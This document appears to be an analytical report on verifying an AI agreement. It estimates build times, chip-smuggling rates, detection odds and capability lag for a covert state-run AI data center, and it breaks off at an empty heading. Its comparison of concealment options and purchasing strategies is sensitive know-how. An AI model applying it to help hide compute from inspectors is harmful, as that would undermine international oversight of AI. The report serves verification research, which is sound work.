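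A data center in a former mine avoids most of the digging. In Fierce Network's *Data centers are ugly. Why not bury them all?*, two operators of such sites say that building in a mine is faster and cheaper because the outer shell doesn't have to withstand as much. They sell space in mines, so their claim deserves some skepticism. Installing equipment can be harder. In Data Center Dynamics' *Growing underground*, one operator says its crew couldn't use a tall crane to place new generators under a 25-foot ceiling and had to take them partly apart. The same site had increased its fuel store to about 12,000 gallons, which created a fire risk next to the computers. That much diesel would power a 100-megawatt (MW) data center for less than two hours. Suitable mines may also be far from the grid, as TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* points out.

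### The penalty for going underwater

Teague and colleagues give the most direct published estimate of how concealment would slow an AI data center. They examined sites on the seabed and concluded that only a well-resourced state could carry out a training run on 100,000 H100e there, and only by accepting "large cost and schedule penalties". They don't estimate the delay in months.

Maintenance is the main difficulty for an undersea data center, more than power or cooling, since submarine cables already carry gigawatts and seawater removes heat well. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day. Many of the usual repairs, such as unplugging and reseating a network connector, must be done by hand, and nobody can reach into a sealed capsule without raising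 it. A state could install enough spare chips and connections to work around the failures, but that would make construction take longer.

The underwater data center industry is also still very small. Teague and colleagues assume 75 to 100 capsules, each using 2 MW, which is more than any independently verified capsule has used. The Chinese company Highlander, the only commercial operator, placed its first commercial module off Hainan in 2023 and its second in February 2025. It finished the first phase of a partly submerged site near Shanghai in October 2025 and began operating it seven months later, at 2.3 MW. Even 75 of the assumed capsules would use 150 MW, about 65 times as much.

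Teague and colleagues think an underground site or a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building is a more likely way to break an agreement. They think the disguised building would be the easiest of the three to set up, because its deliveries and staff would attract little attention. Both kinds of land site may be easier to find once they are running.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

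The nuclear projects needed machinery that their builders couldn't simply buy. In September 2009, seven years after Natanz was exposed, the plant had about 8,000 centrifuges, and only about half were producing enriched uranium. Syria depended on North Korea for its reactor design and for help in obtaining equipment. Data center equipment is mostly standard, and a state with an AI industry already has people who know how to install it. A secret data center wouldn't require the years that Iran spent making and debugging centrifuges, so the nuclear dates probably overstate how long it would take to build.

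Many of the delays also had political causes. Iran suspended work at Natanz to negotiate, appears to have paused work at Fordow when it reorganized its weapons program, and had to alter Fordow after the site was exposed. China lost interest in Project 816 when it began turning its nuclear industry toward civilian uses. A government that badly wants a competitive AI model might not stop construction for reasons like these.

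Another reason to give the mountain sites less weight is that their builders feared bombs. Iran said it chose Fordow's location because of the risk of an American or Israeli attack, and Pickaxe Mountain's halls are up to 100 meters down. A state that worries mainly about inspectors could build closer to the surface, or above ground. But breaking an AI agreement might bring a military response, which would give the state the same reason to dig deep.

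Power and heat, however, are bigger problems for a secret data center than for a secret nuclear site. A small centrifuge plant can run on less than a megawatt, while the hidden facility considered here needs 100 to 150. American analysts found Al Kibar hard to identify partly because they saw no massive electrical supply, ventilation or cooling system. A data center needs a large supply of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat. The Yongbyon reactor, on which Al Kibar was modeled, produces around 25 MW of heat, so a 100 MW data center would have about four times as much to remove. The nuclear record is therefore of little use for estimating how long it takes to obtain that much power secretly, which could be the slowest part of the work.

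### Ranges for three kinds of site

These ranges are build times for a hidden facility of about 100 MW. They assume the chips arrive on time and the state ordered its electrical equipment well in advance. They are judgments based on the cases above, not measurements.

Digging and lining the halls of a new excavation could plausibly take 18 to 36 months. The low end is somewhat shorter than the whole Gjøvik project, and the high end allows for larger halls and bad rock. Installing power, cooling and computers might take another 12 to 24 months. That is well above the five to nine months for fitting out an open site where power is already available and trucks and cranes can reach the building. Limits on crews, contractors and traffic might add 6 to 12 months. The total is 36 to 72 months, with a central estimate of 54.

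Using an existing mine or tunnel replaces excavation with perhaps 3 to 9 months of adaptation. Installation still takes 12 to 24 months, and secrecy probably adds only 3 to 9 months because the project is shorter. The total is 18 to 42 months, with a midpoint of 30.

An above-ground data center disguised as something else can take almost as little time to build as an open one. The range for open construction was 12 to 30 months, with a central estimate of 24. Allowing up to six more months for secrecy gives a range of 12 to 36 months and a central estimate of about 27. Finishing in 12 months requires an existing building that already has power.

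| Kind of site | Range | Central estimate | Extra time over a 24-month open build |
|---|---|---|---|
| New excavation | 36–72 months | 54 months | 30 months |
| Existing underground space | 18–42 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Surface building with a cover purpose | 12–36 months | 27 months | 3 months |

The choice of site affects construction time more than secrecy itself does. The four years in the hypothetical case are realistic, if slightly short, for a state that digs a new hall, but probably far too long for one that disguises a surface building. An analyst who assumes that every hidden facility will be inside a mountain will therefore expect much more warning than a determined state has to give.

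The last column applies only when both builders start from similar conditions. If a state has a suitable empty factory, building openly could take as little as four months, so a secret conversion taking 12 months would be eight months slower.

### Starting before the agreement

All these durations start with site work, which may begin years before a state signs an agreement. If a state starts a 54-month excavation 30 months before an agreement takes effect, only 24 months of work remain. The hidden facility would then be finished as soon after the agreement as an open one. If the halls are ready for equipment when the agreement takes effect, installation plus the allowance for secrecy would take about 15 to 33 months, based on the figures above.

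A government can skip years of digging after it decides to cheat if it already has an underground space, even one it didn't plan as a data center. Iran has another tunnel complex near Pickaxe Mountain, dating from 2007, that Albright and colleagues describe as dormant for more than a decade. Iran began slowly reactivating it around 2020 and was strengthening its entrances in August 2025.

Early work is also harder to recognize. Teague and colleagues point out that undersea cables look like ordinary commercial projects if a state lays them before monitoring begins, and the same should apply to tunnels and large industrial buildings. Old satellite images help somewhat. Researchers used them to date an archive photograph of Fordow's support buildings to 2004 or earlier, which contradicted Iran's account. But when American analysts searched old images of Al Kibar, the only good one showed a building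 whose exterior was already complete. Commercial satellites now take pictures far more often, so records of recent construction should be better. Negotiators could also ask each state to declare its large underground spaces when the agreement begins.

A state that starts building before it signs an agreement waits less time after signing for the data center to be finished, but the construction takes just as long. The analyst should therefore measure the time to completion from the start of site work, to show how hard the project was, and also from the start of monitoring, to show how long inspectors have to catch it. The state can buy the chips last, so a hall dug in 2025 may hold computers bought in 2029.

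### The chance of being found

A longer build gives outsiders more time to find the site. If the chance of discovery is the same every year, call it h, the chance that a site stays hidden for T years is (1−h)^T. At h = 10%, a four-year project has a 66% chance of finishing undiscovered (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 20% the chance falls to 41%. The central estimates for the three kinds of site give these results:

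| Kind of site | Years | Still hidden at 10% a year | Still hidden at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New excavation | 4.5 | 62% | 37% |
| Existing underground space | 2.5 | 77% | 57% |
| Surface building with a cover purpose | 2.25 | 79% | 61% |

The historical cases allow a rough check on h. Natanz stayed hidden for about two years, Fordow for perhaps four, Al Kibar for six (counting until analysts recognized the reactor), and Behjatabad for about one. That is four discoveries in 13 years of secret work, or about 30% a year. Including the 15 years of Project 816 and the 19 months of the Yongbyon centrifuge hall lowers the rate to about 13%, since no outsider is known to have found either site in those periods. The true rate could be lower because the sample omits sites that nobody ever found. It could also be higher today because satellites are better and an agreement would give many governments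 a reason to search. Values of 10% and 20% are reasonable assumptions for working through the arithmetic.

h is unlikely to be constant. Digging and outdoor construction are more visible than work inside a finished building, and the risk may rise again when large deliveries arrive or the site begins drawing power. Suppose the annual chance of detection is 30% during two years of excavation and 10% during two years of installation. The site then has a 40% chance of staying hidden for all four years, almost the same as with a steady 20% annual chance of detection. But if the excavation happened before anyone was looking, only the two years of installation count, and the chance of staying hidden rises to 81%.

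Evidence also accumulates, which would make h rise with time. The search for Fordow began because Natanz had been exposed, and the case against Al Kibar grew over six years from clues that were each inconclusive. h would also rise as more people learn about a project, because more of them can talk. Iran seems to have understood this, since American officials believed that only the most senior people in its atomic energy organization knew about Fordow, according to *Official Comments Qom Disclosure*. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews with staff to be among the more effective ways to verify an AI agreement.

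Differences between sites have the opposite effect. Suppose half of hidden facilities are well hidden, with a 5% annual chance of discovery, and half are poorly hidden, with a 35% chance. The average is initially 20%, but after four years about 50% of the sites remain undiscovered, compared with 41% if every site had a 20% chance each year. Most of the remaining sites are well hidden, so the chance of finding any given one in the fifth year is about 10%. If a search has found nothing for several years, the remaining sites may be harder to find than the average site.

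The formula also treats discovery as a single event, when it can take years. Analysts located the building at Al Kibar a year or more before they knew it was a reactor, and the United States watched Fordow for several years while it gathered proof. Pickaxe Mountain has been under observation for six years, and its contents are still in dispute. Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there after the June 2025 war (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026, *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*), but satellite images can't confirm it and international inspectors have never had access. Construction can continue while other states make up their minds, so for an AI agreement, h should mean the chance that they learn enough to act, which is lower than the chance that somebody notices a new building.

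## Estimating the delay from covert purchasing

The build times above hold only if the chips arrive on time. If a state starts buying covertly when site work starts, and takes A months to gather enough chips and B months to build, the site opens after B months or A + 3 months, whichever is longer. The three months are the usual time from a chip's sale to its use.

A disguised surface building for 100,000 H100e takes about 27 months to build, so the chips cause no delay if at least 4,200 H100e arrive each month. A new excavation takes about 54 months, so 2,000 a month is enough. The best evidence on whether a covert buyer could reach those rates comes from China, where smugglers have been bringing in American-designed AI chips since the United States restricted their export in October 2022.

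### How many chips smugglers took to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI got this figure by averaging two estimates. One starts from chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and news investigations describe a dozen cases totaling about 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up almost 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees at the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only the equivalent of 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 were mostly newer models, so they come to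 about 111,000 H100e.

Epoch AI reduces this total because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of all smuggling. For example, if half of the 282,000 H100e arrived, the estimate would be about 560,000 H100e. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method.

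The other estimate starts from dealers inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold (roughly 200 to 12,000 a year), then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The two methods also overlap, since the same chips can appear in an indictment and in a Chinese dealer's stock. Averaging them gives a narrower range than either alone, which is justified only if their errors are independent. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

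Customs records provide a separate check on the route through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 180,000 H100e at the average price in the Supermicro case, about $17,700 per H100e. That fits Epoch AI's total, though the trade gap doesn't show what was shipped.

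An earlier forecast of chip smuggling was far too low. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their 2025 paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, put the 2024 total at about 140,000, roughly eleven times the earlier figure. Both figures are medians from models, not counts.

Public records capture very little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of $30,000 a chip, those shipments held roughly 450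 chips. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, but they show how heavily Epoch AI's estimate depends on two large cases and a guess about undetected purchases.

C4ADS also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. That sum doesn't measure smuggling, because Nvidia located well over half of the chips.

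### Whether a state could direct the flow

Reports from November 2026 suggest that the Chinese government has been involved in chip smuggling. The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) cites a New York Times report that China's Ministry of State Security had worked for at least two years to overcome Western export restrictions, partly by helping companies smuggle chips. The ministry's chief leads the working group responsible and has repeatedly called the campaign an important duty of his agency, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026).

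The Times had reported a day earlier that about $3.6 billion of Chinese government funding had passed through companies linked to the family or business associates of Megaspeed's chief executive. Some of it paid for data centers that received Nvidia chips. The research behind that report didn't show that the Chinese military had used them, and China calls the espionage allegations "pure fabrication".

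An American indictment from October 2026 describes a more direct sale. Prosecutors accuse a Californian businessman of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, and an FBI official said the buyer was allegedly the Chinese government (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). At Supermicro prices, that would buy about 17,000 H100e, enough for a hidden facility near the bottom of the 10,000 to 100,000 range.

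These allegations matter because most smuggled chips seem to have been spread among many buyers. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. One of the largest single orders on record was for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A hidden program would need more than 40 such orders to reach 100,000 chips. If a ministry can decide who receives smuggled chips, one program could get a much larger share than any ordinary customer.

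Money is unlikely to limit covert purchasing. At Supermicro prices, 100,000 H100e would cost about $1.8 billion. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, which would raise the total to around $3 billion.

### From totals to months

Epoch AI's median estimates of smuggled compute are 159,000 H100e for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025, or about 13,000 and 40,000 a month. Part of the increase came from better chips, as the average smuggled chip went from 0.9 to 1.7 H100e. The number of chips rose 1.7-fold, from 169,000 to 280,000.

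The number of months needed to acquire 100,000 H100e is 100,000 divided by the number the hidden program receives each month. If the program receives 30% of the 2025 flow of 40,000 H100e a month, it needs 100,000 ÷ (40,000 × 0.3), or about 8 months. The last row of the table assumes an agreement cuts the 2025 flow by 90%, which is an illustration rather than a forecast.

| Flow | H100e per month | Months with 10% of the flow | Months with 30% | Months with all of it |
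|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, median | 13,000 | 75 | 25 | 8 |
| 2025, low end | 16,000 | 63 | 21 | 6 |
| 2025, median | 40,000 | 25 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 2025, high end | 107,000 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025, median cut by 90% | 4,000 | 250 | 83 | 25 |

At the 2025 median, a program with a 10% share would have its chips running after 28 months, one month after the disguised surface building was ready. With a 30% share, the building would take longer than the chips at every kind of site. At the 2024 median and a 10% share, the chips would take 78 months, including the final three, and would delay even a data center in a new excavation by two years.

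Individual supply routes have varied just as widely. Prosecutors say that $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China in April and May 2025, which is equivalent to about 29,000 H100e. At that pace, one supplier could deliver 100,000 H100e in about seven months. A route to Russia was much slower. Grunewald and Fist cite Bloomberg's reporting that nearly 9,000 AI chips arrived there through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. At that rate, gathering 100,000 chips would take more than five years.

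A 10% share of the flow seems a reasonable default for a buyer competing in a scattered market, and 30% for a program that its government favors. The record contains no evidence that one program could take the whole flow.

All of these figures assume that the state starts with no chips. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, China already had 660,000 smuggled H100e at the end of 2025, and 100,000 would be about 15% of that. A government that could requisition that many from their current owners might not need to smuggle more, so its purchasing delay could be close to zero.

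### Why a treaty would be harder to evade

The smuggling rates come from a system with weak enforcement. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and Chinese law reportedly limits American investigators there. In 2024 the US export control agency had $55 million for enforcement, and one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald and Fist.

Customs officers catch some shipments. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). At the usual eight chips each, the servers would have held about 580 chips, less than one day's flow at the 2025 rate. Malaysia, which has required permits for shipping such chips since 2025, stopped another $12.2 million of servers in October, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million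 shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

Investigations of large suppliers can take more than a year to cut off supply. The US government opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 but didn't ask Nvidia for sales records until May 2025, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In 2025, 100,000 H100e was about two and a half months of the total flow, so a delay of more than a year could let through enough chips for a hidden facility.

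Under an agreement with chip tracking, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory through packaging to a monitored data center. Koopmanschap and Barten would also presume that any transfer outside the monitored system is forbidden, and would halt production at factories that can't be tracked. If that worked, a hidden facility would have to use chips the state already held when the agreement began. Plan A estimates that 1.5% of these existing chips would go untraced. Chips could still be stolen in transit, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect theft to matter more if small numbers of chips are enough for a violation.

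A state with its own chip industry might try to divert domestic chips instead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output below 4% of Nvidia's in computing capacity, and says the share could be around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Even 1% could be enough. If Nvidia sells 10 million H100e in a year, 1% is 100,000. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, so a site of the same capacity would probably need more chips and more power. Inspectors at the factories would also count these chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories can't currently make frontier chips.

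Buying through many suppliers also increases the risk of exposure. If a program used ten suppliers and each had an independent 25% chance of discovery, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be about 6% (0.75^10). This is only a rough guide, because Epoch AI's 25% applies to quantities of chips rather than to suppliers. Discovery may come too late to stop the chips from arriving, but an investigation of one supplier can reveal years of earlier sales. Inspectors would then know roughly how much computing capacity was missing and could start looking for the building.

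### The order of purchases

If a state buys its chips before building the data center, they become outdated in storage. The stock still counts as 100,000 H100e when the site opens, but the state could have bought better chips later. At the 2024 average, 50,000 smuggled chips came to 47,000 H100e, compared with 86,000 at the 2025 average. The newer chips would also do more computing with a fixed power supply.

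Older chips can stay useful for several years. The first of Nvidia's Hopper chips had gone on sale by 2023, and in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used that generation, according to the Institute for Progress. But a stored stock of chips doesn't grow, while the rest of the world keeps buying more. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate that would multiply it about sixteenfold over three years.

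Buying the chips last avoids most of this loss, but the supply route may have closed by then. Megaspeed, founded in 2023, lost its access to Nvidia within about two years. On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

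Suppose covert supply has a 30% chance of ending each year, and the state needs eight months to gather its chips. If it starts at once, it has a 79% chance of finishing. If it waits 16 months, so that the last chips arrive just before a surface building is ready, the chance falls to 49%. The assumed 30% may be too high under export controls, because total smuggling grew in 2025 even as the rules tightened. It is probably too low under a treaty with chip tracking, and that higher risk would encourage a state to buy before the treaty takes effect.

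A program that can get only a small share of the flow of chips has little freedom to build first and buy later. If gathering the chips takes 25 months and constructing the building takes 27, the state has to start buying almost as soon as construction begins. On opening day, the chips would then be a little over a year past purchase on average.

Transformers and generators have the same long lead times as in open construction, but they go out of date much more slowly than chips, so buying them early sacrifices little performance. If a disguised building needs its transformers 12 months before opening, and they take 36 months to arrive, the state has to order them 48 months before opening, which is 21 months before site work begins. An inspector with access to manufacturers' order books might therefore see the first sign of a hidden facility well before a satellite could. The orders would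 be ambiguous evidence, since factories and power companies buy the same equipment.

If the state orders its transformers only when it breaks ground, they may delay the opening more than the chips or the construction work. If delivery takes 36 months and installation takes three, the site can't open before month 39, a year after the building is otherwise ready. Late cooling equipment would also delay the opening, since the chips can't run without it. The analyst should therefore compare the arrival dates of all these items with the construction schedule and use the latest date.

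### Failures and spare parts

A hidden program also needs replacements for chips that fail. If every interruption in Meta's Llama 3 training run had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 17% a year, which is a rough upper limit. Many interruptions had other causes, such as software and network faults, so 5% to 10% a year is a more reasonable range for planning, though it is still a judgment.

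At those rates, a 100-day training run on 100,000 H100s would lose about 1,400 to 2,700 chips, which would hardly affect the schedule. Keeping the site at full size for four years would take 20,000 to 40,000 spares. Buying them in advance would add 5 to 10 months for a program with 10% of the 2025 flow, or about 2 to 3 months for one with 30%.

The state could instead open on time and let the number of working chips decline. Without replacements, 100,000 chips would fall to about 81,000 after four years at a 5% annual failure rate, and to about 66,000 at 10%. That might be acceptable if the state plans one large training run soon after opening, but it would hurt a program meant to train and run models for years.

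Buying spares later depends on a supply route staying open, and each purchase gives inspectors another chance to find that route. Returning faulty chips to the manufacturer for repair would create a record of who held them. Electrical transformers should fail far less often than chips, but they are harder to replace. If one failed and the site had no spare, a three-year wait for a new one could leave part of the site without power for longer than the building took to construct.

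## Turning the delay into months of frontier progress

To turn a hidden facility's opening date into a capability lag, the analyst needs to know how fast the largest data centers gain computing capacity and power, and how fast training methods improve. The calculation below assumes that no agreement has slowed frontier progress.

### Growth of the largest sites

Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center*, an analysis for Epoch AI, used ten record-setting observations since August 2024 to estimate that the record has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI expects its capacity figures to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, and its opening dates to be within three months, about 80% of the time. When Cottier randomly varied the data to reflect these errors, 90% of the fitted rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

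The record isn't rising steadily at the moment. Cottier expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and expected the record to return to its trend around the end of that year. If Meta's Hyperion reaches 3.7 million H100e in January 2028 as projected, the record will have grown 37-fold in the 40 months since Colossus 1 opened, or just under threefold a year, which is roughly the long-run rate even with the pause. But a secret data center delayed for a year during the pause would fall behind by much less than a normal year of growth.

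Epoch AI gives two figures for the capacity of Colossus 2, the current record holder. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, gives 1.5 million H100e, while its data on individual sites gives 1.1 million. The lags below use the lower figure. Using the higher one would add less than two months to them.

Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the 3.3-fold annual growth in computing capacity by 2.3 gives about 1.4-fold annual growth in computing per megawatt. A hidden facility with a fixed power supply gains that much for each year it waits for better chips. A program short of money would gain about as much, since Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

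A state gets that gain only if it can buy the best chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, and projects 141,000 H100e on 351 MW by early 2028. Its computing power per megawatt would therefore fall by about 16% while the frontier's rose. On this evidence, a hidden program limited to Chinese chips might gain nothing by buying them late.

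### The dispute over algorithmic progress

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which analyzed models released between 2012 and 2023. The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach models to reason through problems and carry out tasks. Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training.

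Researchers have since tried several other methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured how fast the cost of running openly available models fell, then removed the part due to cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fitted a statistical model to test scores and training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) trained small models with old and new techniques and extrapolated the difference to larger ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew a line through the models that used the least compute to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. The intervals in the table come from Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the evidence.

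| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | Pre-training |
| Epoch AI, models from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | Pre-training |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | Inferred from the cost of running models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (2 to 50) | Mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI review, author's best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) | All training |
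| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | All training |

The data behind these figures are thin because developers often keep their training compute secret, and a few unusual models can distort the result. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fivefold improvement every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. The statistical approach has a different weakness. Epoch AI's review acknowledges that one of its author's papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a critic, calculated that because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated.

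MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an already demonstrated capability falls. That is arguably the right quantity for a hidden program, which would be following the frontier. But catching up with less compute often relies on distillation, in which developers train a new model on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation requires access to the stronger model and doesn't help the follower get ahead of it.

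Much of the measured progress probably comes from better training data. An analyst who assumes that a hidden program has up-to-date methods must therefore also assume that it has data as good as the leading companies', or a leaked model that can generate such data. A state that obtained only the published research would gain less than any of these rates imply.

The worked example uses a rate of threefold a year, mainly because it is the most common estimate. That rate is probably too low for today's frontier because it excludes post-training. This section later repeats the example with other rates.

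### From doublings to months

Growth is easiest to count in doublings, because doublings in chips and methods can be added together. At the rates above, the largest site's computing capacity grows by 0.143 doublings a month (one every seven months) and its power by 0.100. A threefold annual improvement in methods adds 0.132 doublings a month. Effective compute at the frontier therefore grows by 0.143 + 0.132 = 0.275 doublings a month, or one every 3.6 months.

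The gap on the day the hidden facility opens is:

gap = size ratio at the start + 0.275 × months elapsed − gains from newer chips − gains from newer methods

Every term is in doublings, so a tenfold size ratio counts as 3.3. Dividing the gap by 0.275 gives the capability lag in months. Setting the size term to zero and counting only the extra months that secrecy adds gives the schedule penalty alone.

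Suppose a secret build takes 48 months and an open one 12, and the state fixes the site's power supply at the start. Twelve months is the fast end of the range for open construction, so this example gives a high estimate of the delay secrecy causes. During the 36 extra months, effective compute at the frontier gains 5.1 doublings from larger sites and 4.8 from better methods. The total of 9.9 doublings is about a 950-fold increase.

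If the hidden facility opens with the same chips and methods the open one would have had, it loses all 36 months of progress. If the state buys the chips at the end of the delay, it gains 0.043 doublings for each month it waits, or 1.5 in total, because newer chips do more with the same power. If the facility's chips are old but its methods are current, it recovers the 4.8 doublings from methods. The last column of the table adds a tenfold scale deficit, measured on the day the open site would have opened.

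| Chips and methods at opening | Gap from the delay, in doublings | Schedule penalty | Tenfold scale deficit | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chips, old methods | 9.9 | 36 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| New chips, old methods | 8.4 | 30 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Old chips, new methods | 5.1 | 19 months | 12 months | 31 months |
| New chips, new methods | 3.6 | 13 months | 12 months | 25 months |

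Even with the newest chips and methods, the state loses 13 months because its power supply stays the same while the frontier's grows twelvefold. It could reduce this loss by adding power during construction, but a larger supply would also be easier to notice.

Each month that the methods are out of date on opening day adds about half a month to the lag, roughly three times the five days or so added by each month of age in the chips. A program whose chips are a little over a year old, because it gathered them slowly, loses about two months compared with one that buys them all at the end. Newer methods leaked by a spy or a careless researcher could save the program far more time than a better smuggling route for chips.

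The build times estimated for the three kinds of hidden site give smaller penalties than the illustration, since they assume a 24-month open build:

| Kind of site | Extra months | Old chips, old methods | New chips, old methods | Old chips, new methods | New chips, new methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New excavation | 30 | 30 | 25 | 16 | 11 |
| Existing underground space | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
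| Surface building with a cover purpose | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Secrecy sets a disguised surface building back by at most about three months of frontier progress. Size sets a site of 100,000 H100e back much further. It is an eleventh the size of Colossus 2, so it would be about 13 months behind even if it opened today.

The same formula applies to the original hypothetical case, a site of 100,000 H100e that a state starts in December 2026 and opens in December 2030. At the start, the largest site is 11 times as large, a lead of 3.5 doublings, and it gains another 6.9 over the 48 months. If the hidden program's methods are up to date, the gap is 10.3 doublings and the lag is about 38 months. An open site of the same size, finished in 24 months, would trail by 25 months, so secrecy accounts for only about 13 of the 38 months.

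That calculation assumes the site has a fixed 100,000 H100e. If the state instead fixed the site's power at the level 100,000 H100e needs in 2026 and installed 2030 chips, the site would hold about 420,000 H100e and the lag would be about 30 months. The lag changes by more than half a year depending on whether power or chip supply limits the program, so an analyst needs to know which one does.

### How sensitive the result is

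Faster algorithmic progress makes leaked methods more valuable and hardware less so. The table repeats the 36-month example with a range of rates:

| Improvement in methods per year | New chips, old methods | Old chips, new methods | New chips, new methods | Tenfold scale deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 29 months | 23 months | 16 months | 15 months |
| 3-fold | 30 months | 19 months | 13 months | 12 months |
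| 10-fold | 32 months | 12 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 50-fold | 33 months | 8 months | 6 months | 5 months |

With old chips and old methods, the penalty is 36 months however fast methods improve, because the frontier passed that level exactly 36 months earlier. If methods improve tenfold a year, which may be closer to the truth than threefold, a hidden program with current chips and methods would lose nine months to the delay and another eight to operating at a tenth of the scale. The total would be 17 months, compared with 25 at the threefold rate. The uncertainty about compute growth matters less. If methods improve threefold a year, the penalty with old chips and new methods runs from 15.5 to 21.5 months over Cottier's range of 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold compute growth a year.

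All of this assumes that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one, which may not be true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP of training compute, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady series of inventions may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as training runs get bigger.

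A hidden facility could copy those inventions but would gain less from them. In the extreme case, where all measured algorithmic progress came from scaling up, a site with a tenth of the frontier's computing capacity could only match what the frontier could do when its sites were that size. If frontier capacity doubles every seven months, that was 23 months earlier instead of 12. The 13-month penalty for a site with new chips and new methods would rise to 25 months.

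The extreme case is unlikely. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, hundreds of millions of times less than the largest known training run. Epoch AI's review also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. But the effect probably exists to some degree, so on this account the lags for small sites with new methods are more likely too short than too long.

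### Training across several sites

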